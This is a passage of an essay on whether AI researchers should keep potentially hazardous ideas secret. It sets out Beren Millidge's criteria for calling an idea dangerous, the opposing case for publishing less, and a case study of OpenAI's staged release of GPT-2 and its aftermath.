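The AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote in 2023 that he had entered AI safety persuaded that people should keep potentially dangerous ideas secret. After seeing how this worked in practice, he came to think that they should do so only in exceptional cases, and that anyone who calls an AI idea hazardous should first have strong evidence.

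He reported that he had many times heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous and likely to advance AI substantially. When they later told him the idea, he recognized it as one that had been in the published literature for several years. Other researchers had tried these ideas with very mixed success, so the ideas were not widely used and their new inventors had not heard of them.

Millidge thinks that believing an idea is dangerous helps cause the mistake. A thorough literature search is tedious, and someone who has already decided not to pursue an idea has little reason to do one. Testing the idea takes more work, and colleagues may disapprove because a successful test would advance AI. So the inventor never learns that the idea is old or doesn't work. They conclude instead that dangerous ideas are easy to find, and become more likely to believe in the next one.

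People who keep an idea secret also can't be corrected by outsiders, who might know of an earlier paper or see an obvious flaw. According to Millidge, this is a bigger problem for safety research than for the rest of AI research, which has far more people and shares its results more freely. He doubts that a small circle of trusted experts can replace outside criticism, because they would soon have too many ideas to assess and because most of the important insights in a field come from people outside any such circle.

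Millidge's other explanation is status. People who say they have a hazardous idea imply that they are both intelligent and responsible, and nobody can refute them without hearing the idea. He compares this to a market in which nobody can bet that a price will fall. Within an organization, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, much as Kantrowitz described in government. Leaders can defend a decision by saying their reasons are too dangerous to share, and a cynical leader could use the same excuse to isolate employees or threaten a whistleblower. Millidge says most of these problems can arise without bad intentions.

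Millidge would accept a claim that an AI idea is hazardous only with strong evidence on four points:

1. The idea advances AI capabilities substantially, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.
2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. The field does not already know about it.
4. It has no implications for safety, so there is no reason to expect that publishing it would help safety research more than it helps AI capabilities.

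He says people should generally not share, for example, a completely new technique that makes training AI a hundred times faster.

His evidence is limited because he does not say how many ideas he heard or how many turned out to be old. He could also judge only the ideas that people eventually told him about, and anyone with a truly powerful idea had the most reason to keep it secret. But his report agrees with better evidence from other fields, including the patent applications that examiners reject and the Erdős problems that someone had already solved.

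The second condition is the most open to dispute. Few individuals can afford to test an idea on large AI systems. Byrnes also used the example of rockets to argue that an important idea may fail every test until other parts of the technology exist. Outside AI, testing would be reckless when the test itself could cause the harm, as with mirror bacteria. In such cases a discoverer can still search the literature and ask one qualified person to look for a flaw.

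Some people in AI safety want researchers to publish far less than they do now. They argue that almost any insight into AI could help someone build a dangerous system, and that the people trying to build powerful AI greatly outnumber those trying to make it safe. They therefore think that unless an idea helps safety more than it helps capabilities, a researcher should share it only with trusted colleagues or keep it private. They also argue that each new mention of an already public idea can do a little harm, because most people have not noticed the idea or are not using it.

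Both sides agree that safety researchers are the smaller group, but they draw opposite conclusions. Millidge thinks the smaller group loses most when ideas stop circulating. His opponents expect safety researchers to need outside ideas less, because the careful thinking that led them to worry about AI should also help them find their own solutions. That is a large assumption, and the closed research at MIRI does not support it. Supporters of the advice also admit that there is no good system for sharing AI research privately, so a person without trusted colleagues would have to stay silent and would get no criticism.

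The dispute matters less for the most serious cases, since both sides would hold back a proven technique for training AI a hundred times faster. They disagree mainly about untested ideas, and most people who worry that they have a dangerous idea haven't tested it.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's decision to withhold the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 is unusual because the company stated its fear publicly, so others could later compare the fear with what happened. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior. OpenAI published a paper about it but released only a small version with 124 million. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) lists how OpenAI thought people might misuse the larger versions: to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and mass-produce abusive posts on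 social media.

OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI nine months to study the risks and consult other researchers.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Some, including the company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, also held back their own large models. That month the chipmaker Nvidia trained a version more than five times as large as GPT-2.

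The two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their full-size copy while OpenAI was still withholding the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. They had to rebuild the training data, which OpenAI had also kept private. Researchers still use their version of the data, which was getting close to 500,000 downloads a month four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

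OpenAI had already described GPT-2 in its paper and shown that it worked, so these replications were not independent discoveries. In Bostrom's terms, the company released the idea and withheld the data. The students' copy came between six and nine months after February, and that gap is a measure of how long missing details can hold back people who already know what to build.

In November OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. One of its partners, a center that studies terrorism, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as such models improved.

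The delay helped OpenAI measure the danger more than it helped remove it. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But defenders still had no reliable way to recognize the model's text. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, and one post in a hundred came from GPT-2, people would have written about 84 percent of the posts it flagged.

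GPT-2 now looks like a false alarm, though OpenAI's broader worry was about later, better models. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." The publicity probably did some harm, since it gave other groups a reason to prove that they could build the same thing. Clark defended the exercise as practice. He argued that if researchers ever built something far more dangerous, they would need earlier examples of how to handle it, and somebody had to create them.

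Later developers could not count on nine months for a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages. At first, people would be able to use it only on hosted computers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the model's weights leaked after 12 days.
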